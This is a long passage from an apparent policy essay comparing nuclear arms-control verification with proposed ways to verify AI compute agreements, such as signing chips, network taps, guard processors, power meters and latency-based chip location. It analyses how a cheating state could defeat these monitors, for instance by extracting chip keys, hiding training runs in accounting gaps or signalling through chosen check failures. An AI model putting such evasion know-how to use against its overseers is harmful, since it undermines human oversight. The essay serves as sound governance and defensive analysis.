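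*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a way to keep a sealed declaration up to date. Each warhead would have a "passport", a chain of sealed records, and its owner would add a record whenever the warhead moved or went for maintenance. With each record, the owner would supply a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty, for instance that the warhead had not gone to a forbidden place. The rival could check the proof without learning where the warhead was. Each record would use both American and Russian hash functions, so neither side would have to trust the other's function. The team behind the idea showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

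The proof shows that the records follow the rules, but not that they are true. Perry argues that both countries already keep accurate databases of their warheads because mistakes could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and that a second, false set of books would be risky to maintain. That is plausible for warheads but less obvious for a warehouse full of computer chips, because an owner could leave a few thousand out of the records without any danger to itself.

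### How much a sample can show

Inspectors can detect violations without opening every record. Suppose a state has sealed declarations for 1,000 sites, 20 of which break the rules, and inspectors visit 100 at random. The chance that they miss the first bad site is 900 in 1,000. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the second is 899 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about a 12% chance of missing them all, and so about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

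| Declared sites that break the rules, out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 random inspections find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | More than 99% |

A sample is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but likely to miss a single bad site. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one site can do. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. An extra missile in an arsenal of thousands would not be significant by that standard, but a secret data centre could be if it were large enough to train a model that gave its owner a decisive lead.

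The sites to inspect also have to be chosen at random. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites that are already known. It could then leave every violation until last, and a hundred successful inspections would prove very little about the remaining sites. The Americans could not pick squares on the map at random either, since only about one in a thousand would contain a site. They would need to draw from a separate numbered list of the sites, also sealed.

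A sample of any size will miss a site that the state left off the list. A careful state that wanted to cheat would follow the rules at all 1,000 declared sites and do the forbidden work at an undeclared 1,001st. Only satellites, informants or some other source of information could reveal that site.

Every inspection also reveals a location. An attacker that knew only a tenth of the sites couldn't disarm the state, so a small sample may be safe enough. But if the inspectors in the example came back the next year and visited another 100 sites, their chance of having caught at least one of the 20 would rise to about 99%, and their government would know where 200 of the sites were. Under a permanent agreement with inspections at that rate, it would know them all after ten years, unless the state could move what it kept there.

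### Proving what an object is without showing its design

If a treaty limited warheads, inspectors would also want to confirm that an object awaiting destruction was a real warhead and not a dummy. But the measurements that could confirm this would reveal how to build a warhead.

In 2014 Glaser, who helped design the North Korean scheme, and two other researchers proposed a test that avoids this. The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object towards a set of detectors. More neutrons get through the thin parts than the thick ones, so the pattern of counts would normally reveal the design. To prevent that, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that cancels out the pattern.

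Suppose a genuine warhead would give counts of 300 in one detector and 700 in another. Before the test, the owner loads the first with 700 counts and the second with 300. After the test both read 1,000, as does every other detector. The inspectors can conclude from the matching readings that the object is genuine, but they learn nothing about its shape. A dummy would let through a different pattern of neutrons, so the readings would not match.

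The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose which to use on the object and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. If the owner prepares one set for the dummy and one for the reference, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will swap them and expose the trick. After ten such tests, the owner's chance of escaping would be less than one in a thousand.

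The test depends on having a genuine reference warhead. The inspectors might take one at random from a deployed missile, since a dummy there would leave the owner without a working weapon. The test also does not show how many other warheads exist. The X-ray device that American inspectors used under the INF Treaty had the same limitation.

The owner can also run the test away from where it normally keeps the warhead. This may be more useful to an AI rival than the neutron technique, because the rival can take small objects to the inspectors.

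### Weights that move and data centres that don't

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the escrow by Philippe and colleagues among the cryptographic tools that could help verify an AI agreement. How much protection the escrow would give depends on what a government put in the sealed list.

Stored weights are the easiest thing to hide again after an inspection. An owner could show inspectors a drive, prove with a hash that it held a particular model, and move it to another city that evening. The owner wouldn't need a 227-tonne decoy, because one drive looks much like another.

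But a count of model copies would be of very little use, because inspectors could never rule out another copy. The Soviet Union could have counted MX missiles because each one was huge, expensive and visible when it left the assembly area, whereas another copy of a model costs no more than the drive that stores it. A chain of sealed records would not help either, because an owner could make a copy without recording it.

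The owner could still prove that it had at least ten copies by showing ten drives at the same time. This would be worth doing if it wanted to convince a rival that a first strike could not destroy its AI. Proving a minimum is generally much easier than proving a maximum, because an owner can show what it has but can't easily show that it has nothing else. A side that wants to deter an attack or negotiate better terms usually needs to prove only a minimum, while an agreement to limit AI requires proof of a maximum.

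A large data centre presents the reverse problem. It is easy to count, but its owner can't move it after an inspection. The MX plan made sense because a shelter cost much less than the missile inside it, so the Air Force could afford 22 empty ones for each missile. With AI, the building is the expensive part. An owner could move its best model between ten data centres to hide its location, but an attacker would still benefit from destroying any of the ten. Fake data centres would not help much either. Each empty MX shelter would have needed a dummy load of perhaps 20 kilowatts, whereas a decoy for the largest AI sites would have to draw hundreds of megawatts to look real from above.

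A sealed version of the register that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore protect only the smaller sites. Suppose a country had 1,000 of these and revealed 100 more each time it updated the register, every 90 days. The rival would know where about 400 were after a year and where all of them were after two and a half. The seal would delay disclosure, which could be useful while the two sides were still deciding whether to trust each other, but it would do little for them in the long run.

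### Counting chips from the factory

A government might avoid most of these inspections by counting chips as they are made, as START's negotiators counted missiles from the factory gate. This method suits advanced AI chips because only a few companies can make them. If those companies recorded every chip's serial number and buyer, the records would give an upper limit on how many chips a country could have, without anyone needing to visit a data centre.

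The seller's records might contain delivery addresses, which would give a rival the list the buyer wanted to keep secret. But the records could be sealed in layers. Philippe and colleagues design their records so that a state can reveal the basic facts about a site and keep the details sealed. A chip record could do the reverse, revealing the type and quantity but keeping the address sealed. Building on Perry's method, a government could keep every record sealed and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the quantities add up to its declared total.

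Inspectors could then test the total by sampling chips instead of sites. Suppose a country declares a million chips and the inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random. The owner has two weeks to bring those chips, or the servers that contain them, to a neutral building. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. They would not learn where the chips had come from, especially if every chip had the same deadline regardless of distance. The chips would need identifiers that were hard to forge, as mobile missiles did under START. Otherwise, the owner could answer every request with a relabeled spare.

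Nobody has tried this with AI chips, and it would have several weaknesses. Companies sold large numbers of chips before any such agreement existed, and some have changed hands or been smuggled across borders. Chips also break, and an owner could report working ones as scrap. A country that makes its own chips could keep some of them out of the records, so inspectors would have to watch its factories, as American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory. That would reveal where those factories are, though a large chip factory is no easier to hide than a large data centre.

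Small errors would matter more than they did with missiles. If the records for a million chips were wrong by 1%, 10,000 chips could be missing. Scher and colleagues propose a threshold of sixteen H100s, so the missing chips could form 625 clusters that should have been in the register. They could not match the largest data centres, which have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of chips. Factory records are therefore better suited to verifying a ban on very large secret projects than a complete halt.

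If a government wanted only to show its strength, it might not need the records at all. Its rival could set it a calculation that would take a certain amount of compute to finish by a deadline. A correct answer in time would prove that the government had access to at least that much compute, without revealing where the chips were. The government could have rented some of the chips from an ally, and it would have to interrupt its other work, but it could repeat the demonstration whenever its rival had doubts. The rival would still not know what the chips were used for the rest of the year.

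## Whether the use of compute can be verified without exposing the data centre

A government could know its rival's total compute without knowing how the rival was using it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The owner of a data centre has to prove that it has described its declared jobs accurately. Its rival has to rule out undeclared jobs in both known and hidden data centres.

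They describe six sources of evidence: features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think each could eventually be enough on its own to verify compliance, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### What counts as confidential

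Nearly all of these proposals promise confidentiality, which mainly means hiding the contents of the computing. Baker and colleagues define it as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack of Oxford and others, also covers personal, corporate and state secrets, on the assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use the inspected machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from August 2026, aims to protect model weights, code, training data and users' privacy.

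None of these descriptions includes the data centre's location among the information to be protected. A design could therefore work as promised without hiding the location from an attacker.

### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. This is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant current example because its sealed area is on the AI chip itself rather than on the ordinary processor beside it.

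To prove how it had been used, such a chip would start only with approved software and record a hash of each program and model it ran. It would then sign the record with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that this chip had signed the record and that nobody had changed it since. A government might learn that 10,000 chips had run an approved chatbot all month, without seeing the weights or anyone's conversations.

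The owner, however, keeps the chip in its own building and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. If it extracts the private key, it can sign false records while the chip works on something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The owner may also distrust the chip, since a Chinese data centre might have to rely on an American design. Baker and colleagues think this approach could give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but owners might have to replace chips that are not secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the approach still needs research before governments could rely on it.

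A signed record looks the same wherever it comes from. The owner could collect all the records at one office and forward them, so in principle this design can hide where the chips are as well as what they are doing. But Scher and colleagues argue that, in practice, an owner could probably get around remote checks if nobody else knew where its chips were, for example by not updating the chips' internal software. Inspectors also couldn't check hidden chips for signs of tampering.

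### Sealed records of network traffic

*A system overview* takes the opposite approach and assumes that neither state trusts any of the other's chips. For three decades, according to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers tried to build electronics that both sides would trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A saboteur in a chip factory can corrupt a processor without adding a component or changing its layout. The draft therefore has each side use its own computers and connects them with optical parts simple enough for both to inspect. It would work like this:

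1. A tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. It hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the rival, while the owner keeps the data.
2. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of whatever the tap sends out. The owner recalculates the hashes to check that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. Later, the rival picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre, with everything needed to repeat the job.
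4. Each side's computer in the room has the job run again, compares the result with the record and checks whether the job broke any rules.
5. If the two computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

One clever precaution is that the powerful machine that repeats a job never receives the result the owner claimed, so it can't copy that result to fake a match. Another is that the owner's equipment can resend outgoing messages at random times, which stops the rival's devices from hiding information in the timing.

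*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the tap in more detail. The tap is meant to account for the traffic of a known cluster, so it would not help anyone find a secret one.

Random sampling works much as it does for sealed declarations, because the owner commits to its records before the rival chooses which to check. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. A mismatch would not prove cheating, since a memory error or a bug in the checking software could also cause one. The draft leaves negotiators to decide what should happen after a mismatch.

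The rival's computer could also send information by choosing which checks to fail. With ten checks, it could send any one of 1,024 messages. The draft therefore calls for a limit on failures, after which the two sides would investigate.

The design suits a chatbot service better than training. Chips that run a chatbot can work in groups of a few hundred, with little traffic between groups. A training run may connect the whole cluster, so the taps would have to surround all of it or copy far more data. This is a drawback for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which is mainly about training.

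Hashes hide the content of the traffic but not its volume. If the tap produced one hash for every megabyte, a rival could tell how busy the servers were by counting the hashes. The owner could send hashes at a constant rate and fill the gaps with meaningless ones, but its rival would then want proof that the filler didn't hide real jobs.

None of this would work at a secret site. The draft assumes continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the data centre, random inspections of the optical parts, and the rival's sensors to detect radio or sound signals. It also allows for guards of "diverse backgrounds", who would watch one another.

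### Guard processors and slow cables

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and supervises it. Scher and Thiergart, who credit the idea to Petrie and others, say it could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared, or control which other chips it could connect to. If somebody tried to open the case, the device could destroy the chip. They wrote in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need new hardware around the chip.

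The self-destruct mechanism would protect the device from a dishonest owner, but an attacker that learned how to trigger it might be able to disable a whole cluster without a missile strike.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a much simpler idea, slowing down the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything else. Suppose the slow link carried one gigabit a second. It could send a thousand words of text in well under a thousandth of a second, so the chips could still run a chatbot. But to train a very large model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. If each exchange were a terabyte, it would take a little over two hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take about two and a half years.

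Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so trade secrets would be fairly safe. A limit on data exchange between chips would become weaker, though, if developers found ways to train with less of it. The inspectors would also learn how the cluster's network was laid out, which would help anyone who wanted to cut the cables.

### Power meters and spare hours

A rival may be able to rule out a forbidden training run without knowing what every chip did. If the owner can prove what its chips were doing for most of the year, the remaining hours may be too few for such a run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

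Even a small gap in a data centre's records could hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about the most an H100 could achieve. Over 90 days, the chips could run for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 556,000 of them. Records that accounted for 97% of the time would therefore leave room for a forbidden run. To rule out an unapproved run of 10²² operations, the records would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the time.

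Larger sites are even harder to check. Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 processors. If these were as fast as the chips in the example and could all work on one job, they could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over an hour. Daley points out that an agreement gives no warning if a forbidden run is discovered only after the owner has trained and copied the model. Monthly checks of the records would therefore be much too slow at a site this large.

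Power meters could help show whether the records were complete. Chips generally draw more power when they work harder, so inspectors could estimate how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and compare that with the meter readings. Baker and colleagues propose combining these readings with reruns of sampled jobs on a small cluster that both sides had secured.

But even a small measurement error could hide a lot of computing. A meter that is wrong by 1% at a 100-megawatt site can miss a megawatt. That is enough to run about 700 chips, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, and 700 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. An owner could also claim that a job needs more computing than it does and use the spare capacity for something else.

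Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by its power use if the data centre's owner tried to disguise it. It might be feasible if the owner briefly let inspectors see its code, so they could learn what the power use of each kind of job looked like. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is about the limits of this kind of evidence.

Power readings can help an attacker too. They could show when a site was busiest and how much load each transformer carried. Iran's attacks in the Gulf showed how much damage interrupting a data centre's power can do.

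### What each design reveals

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think governments could use them soonest. But a witness who knows about violations also knows other things, and may reveal those too. For example, an engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret training run may also tell it where the backups are.

The table compares the designs. The entries on what an attacker could infer are based on how each design works, and nobody has tested them against a hostile state.

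| Design | What the rival learns | What stays hidden | What an attacker could still infer | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign their own records | Which programs and models each chip ran | Weights, code and data; possibly the site | How many chips are active, and when | Needs research; existing chips may not withstand a state |
| Network taps and rerun jobs | Hashes, and verdicts on sampled jobs | The contents of the traffic | The site and how busy it is | A working draft that would use mostly existing parts |
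| FlexHEG devices | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Weights, code and data | The site; perhaps how to trigger the self-destruct | Possibly two years for one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Slow cables between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train a model together | Everything the chips compute | The site and its network layout | Small changes to existing technology |
| Power meters | How hard the chips are working | What they compute | The site, its schedule and its power supply | Unsolved technical problems |
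| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff reveal | Nothing for certain | Possibly the sites and the backups | Usable soon, but of uncertain value |

Of the technical designs in the table, only chips that sign their own records could verify the use of compute without the rival knowing where the chips are, and governments can't yet rely on them. All the other designs need people or equipment at the site.

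Revealing the location of the largest data centres hardly matters, because satellites can find them anyway. It matters more for smaller sites, and the number exposed depends on the agreement's threshold. Baker and colleagues consider rules that apply only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, while Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster of more than sixteen H100s. The higher threshold would mostly cover buildings that an attacker already knows about, but the lower one could reveal many others, even if cryptography protected the information inside them.

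There are good reasons to choose a low threshold. Harack and his co-authors assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement that ignored small data centres would be easy to evade. Scher and colleagues add that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of sixteen chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would exceed it. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

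### Chip location checks

An inspector might be able to check roughly where a chip is without visiting the data centre. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key to another device.

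Scher and Thiergart regard it as an advantage that such checks might reveal only a chip's general location. A circle with a radius of 200 kilometres covers about 125,000 square kilometres, the same as the largest deployment area START I allowed for mobile missiles. But a data centre, unlike a missile truck, can't move around within that area, so an attacker can take its time searching the circle.

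More servers would also make the estimate more precise. If two servers are 390 kilometres apart and both receive a reply after two thousandths of a second, the chip must be where their circles overlap, an area of about 600 square kilometres. Real networks add delays, so the results would usually be less precise. But a rival that could choose where to put its servers and repeat the test whenever it liked would gradually build a useful map. The map would also stay up to date, whereas Scher and colleagues' register could be 90 days old.

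The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on a few widely spaced servers. If an agreement only required chips to stay in a particular country, a neutral operator could take the measurements and report only whether each chip had passed. The operator's records would still be valuable to a spy, and the check would not cover unregistered chips.

### Gathering chips and weights

Centralising compute would make monitoring easier by leaving less to monitor, and Scher and Thiergart argue that it would also reduce the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needed. To find the chips, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and the work of intelligence agencies. A rival that took part in this search would learn many of the locations it would need to target in a first strike, even before anyone filed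 a register.

Gathering chips at fewer sites also lets an attacker destroy more of them with each strike. An owner could instead spread its chips among many monitored sites, but each site would need its own taps, guards and inspections.

Restricting the weights might be more dangerous. An agreement on how states use their models is hard to enforce if an owner can secretly run another copy elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring inside it. A strict version of this would forbid hidden backups, the one thing an AI rival can easily protect by keeping a location secret. If a rival had ten hidden backups, each with an even chance of surviving, the risk of losing them all would be about 0.1%. If its only copies were in two declared data centres, each with a 95% chance of being destroyed, the risk would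 be about 90%.

A compromise might be to allow encrypted backups elsewhere and divide the key between the owner and a neutral country. The owner could not run a backup secretly, and bombing the declared sites would not destroy every copy. But after an attack the owner would need the neutral country's half of the key, and that country might be afraid to release it.

Verification could also create a new target. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* would require a data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private computations. Scher and Thiergart likewise describe rerunning jobs in a data centre that everyone trusts. An attack on it would probably not destroy either side's AI, since each would have its own copies, but it would stop the checks just when suspicion was highest. *A system overview* instead proposes putting a sealed room in every monitored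 data centre, so that no confidential data leaves the owner's site, but this would place the rival's equipment inside the owner's most important buildings.

*Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors at a data centre beside a missile base could hardly avoid seeing some of the base, and a few kilometres of distance might solve that problem fairly cheaply.

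### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks better technology may not make agreement easier, because the problems of verification make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs. One side fears that its rival will use the data to work out other secrets, so it provides less. The rival is then less sure that the first side is complying, and uses better AI to analyse the data it receives. This may catch more violations, but the first side finds it harder to know what else the rival could discover, so it becomes even more cautious, and the rival then asks for more access.

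Domestic politics can speed up the loop. Drawing on work by the arms control historian Nancy Gallagher, Daley argues that governments, rather than instruments, determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. During the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, scientists realised that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

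The same could happen with limits on computing. Sceptics could ask whether inspectors would notice a run divided among twenty companies, or one that got the same result with fewer operations. Some of these objections would identify real weaknesses, and others would be attempts to block the agreement. If negotiators responded to each one by demanding closer inspection, the other side would have more reason to fear spying.

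Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He says designers should also test how much leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. He notes that recent research on minimal disclosure demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think this shows that a whole inspection system could be filterable against a hostile state. He expects his remedies to slow the loop but not stop it.

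### The engineers' case

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. He published it four months before Daley's essay, but its designs answer some of Daley's concerns.

*A system overview* comes closest to filterability. The owner can see every message that leaves the rival's equipment and keeps all the underlying data. Daley worries about what a rival could extract from stored records with future AI. Under this design, the rival would store only hashes and short verdicts, from which even a much better AI could learn very little about the data.

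However, the same design would let the rival recheck old records with newer software. That would deter cheating, because a cheat could not know what future software would detect. But the owner would be agreeing to checks that nobody had yet devised. It could insist on approving each new program first, but a refusal would look suspicious.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) offers another way to limit leakage. An AI auditor examines private material, such as a company's code, inside a trusted execution environment and gives only true-or-false answers. The system restricts the number of questions and sets a mathematical bound on how much the answers can reveal. In tests that included the wrong codebases, it correctly identified which codebases met the requirements.

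Limiting the number of questions would not be enough to protect a location, because eighteen well-chosen true-or-false answers can identify one of the 151,200 squares into which Philippe and colleagues divided North Korea. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which questions may be asked. One version of *Agentic Witnessing* also sends some of the private data to the company that runs the AI model, which no government would allow if the company belonged to its rival.

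Baker and colleagues would instead address doubt by combining several independent kinds of evidence. A government might accept a weaker network tap, for example, if whistleblowers and power meters would probably expose the same violation. This could slow Daley's loop, since no single method would have to be perfect, but it could also speed it up if sceptics demanded every method at full strength, because each one exposes something different. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could compromise sensitive information.

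Daley is probably too pessimistic about protecting the computations themselves, since the engineers have at least a plausible plan for letting the owner control what information leaves the data centre. His argument is stronger elsewhere, because hashing cannot stop a rival from combining satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records with data on when a cluster is busy. The designs also do nothing about domestic opponents who will always demand another inspection.

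### From designs to negotiations

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *A system overview* aims for equipment that governments could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. The overview is a draft and invites engineers to find its mistakes. An attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment until it found a method that worked.

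In 2025 neither the United States nor China seemed eager for strict limits. Scher and colleagues wrote that they were not yet worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Baker and colleagues wrote that lawmakers in both countries appeared to be retreating from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind. The two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, but agreeing to talk does not commit either to letting the other's equipment into a data centre.

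Daley suggests that technical work could begin before the politics is settled. A group of scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. AI is moving too fast for such a long project, so he proposes short rounds of tests, at first unofficial or run separately by each country. Chipmakers, AI laboratories, cloud companies and intelligence agencies would measure what each verification system could detect, how much information it leaked and how quickly it gave a warning. They could use a cluster built for the purpose, so that a successful attack would expose nobody's secrets. However, a government that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret.
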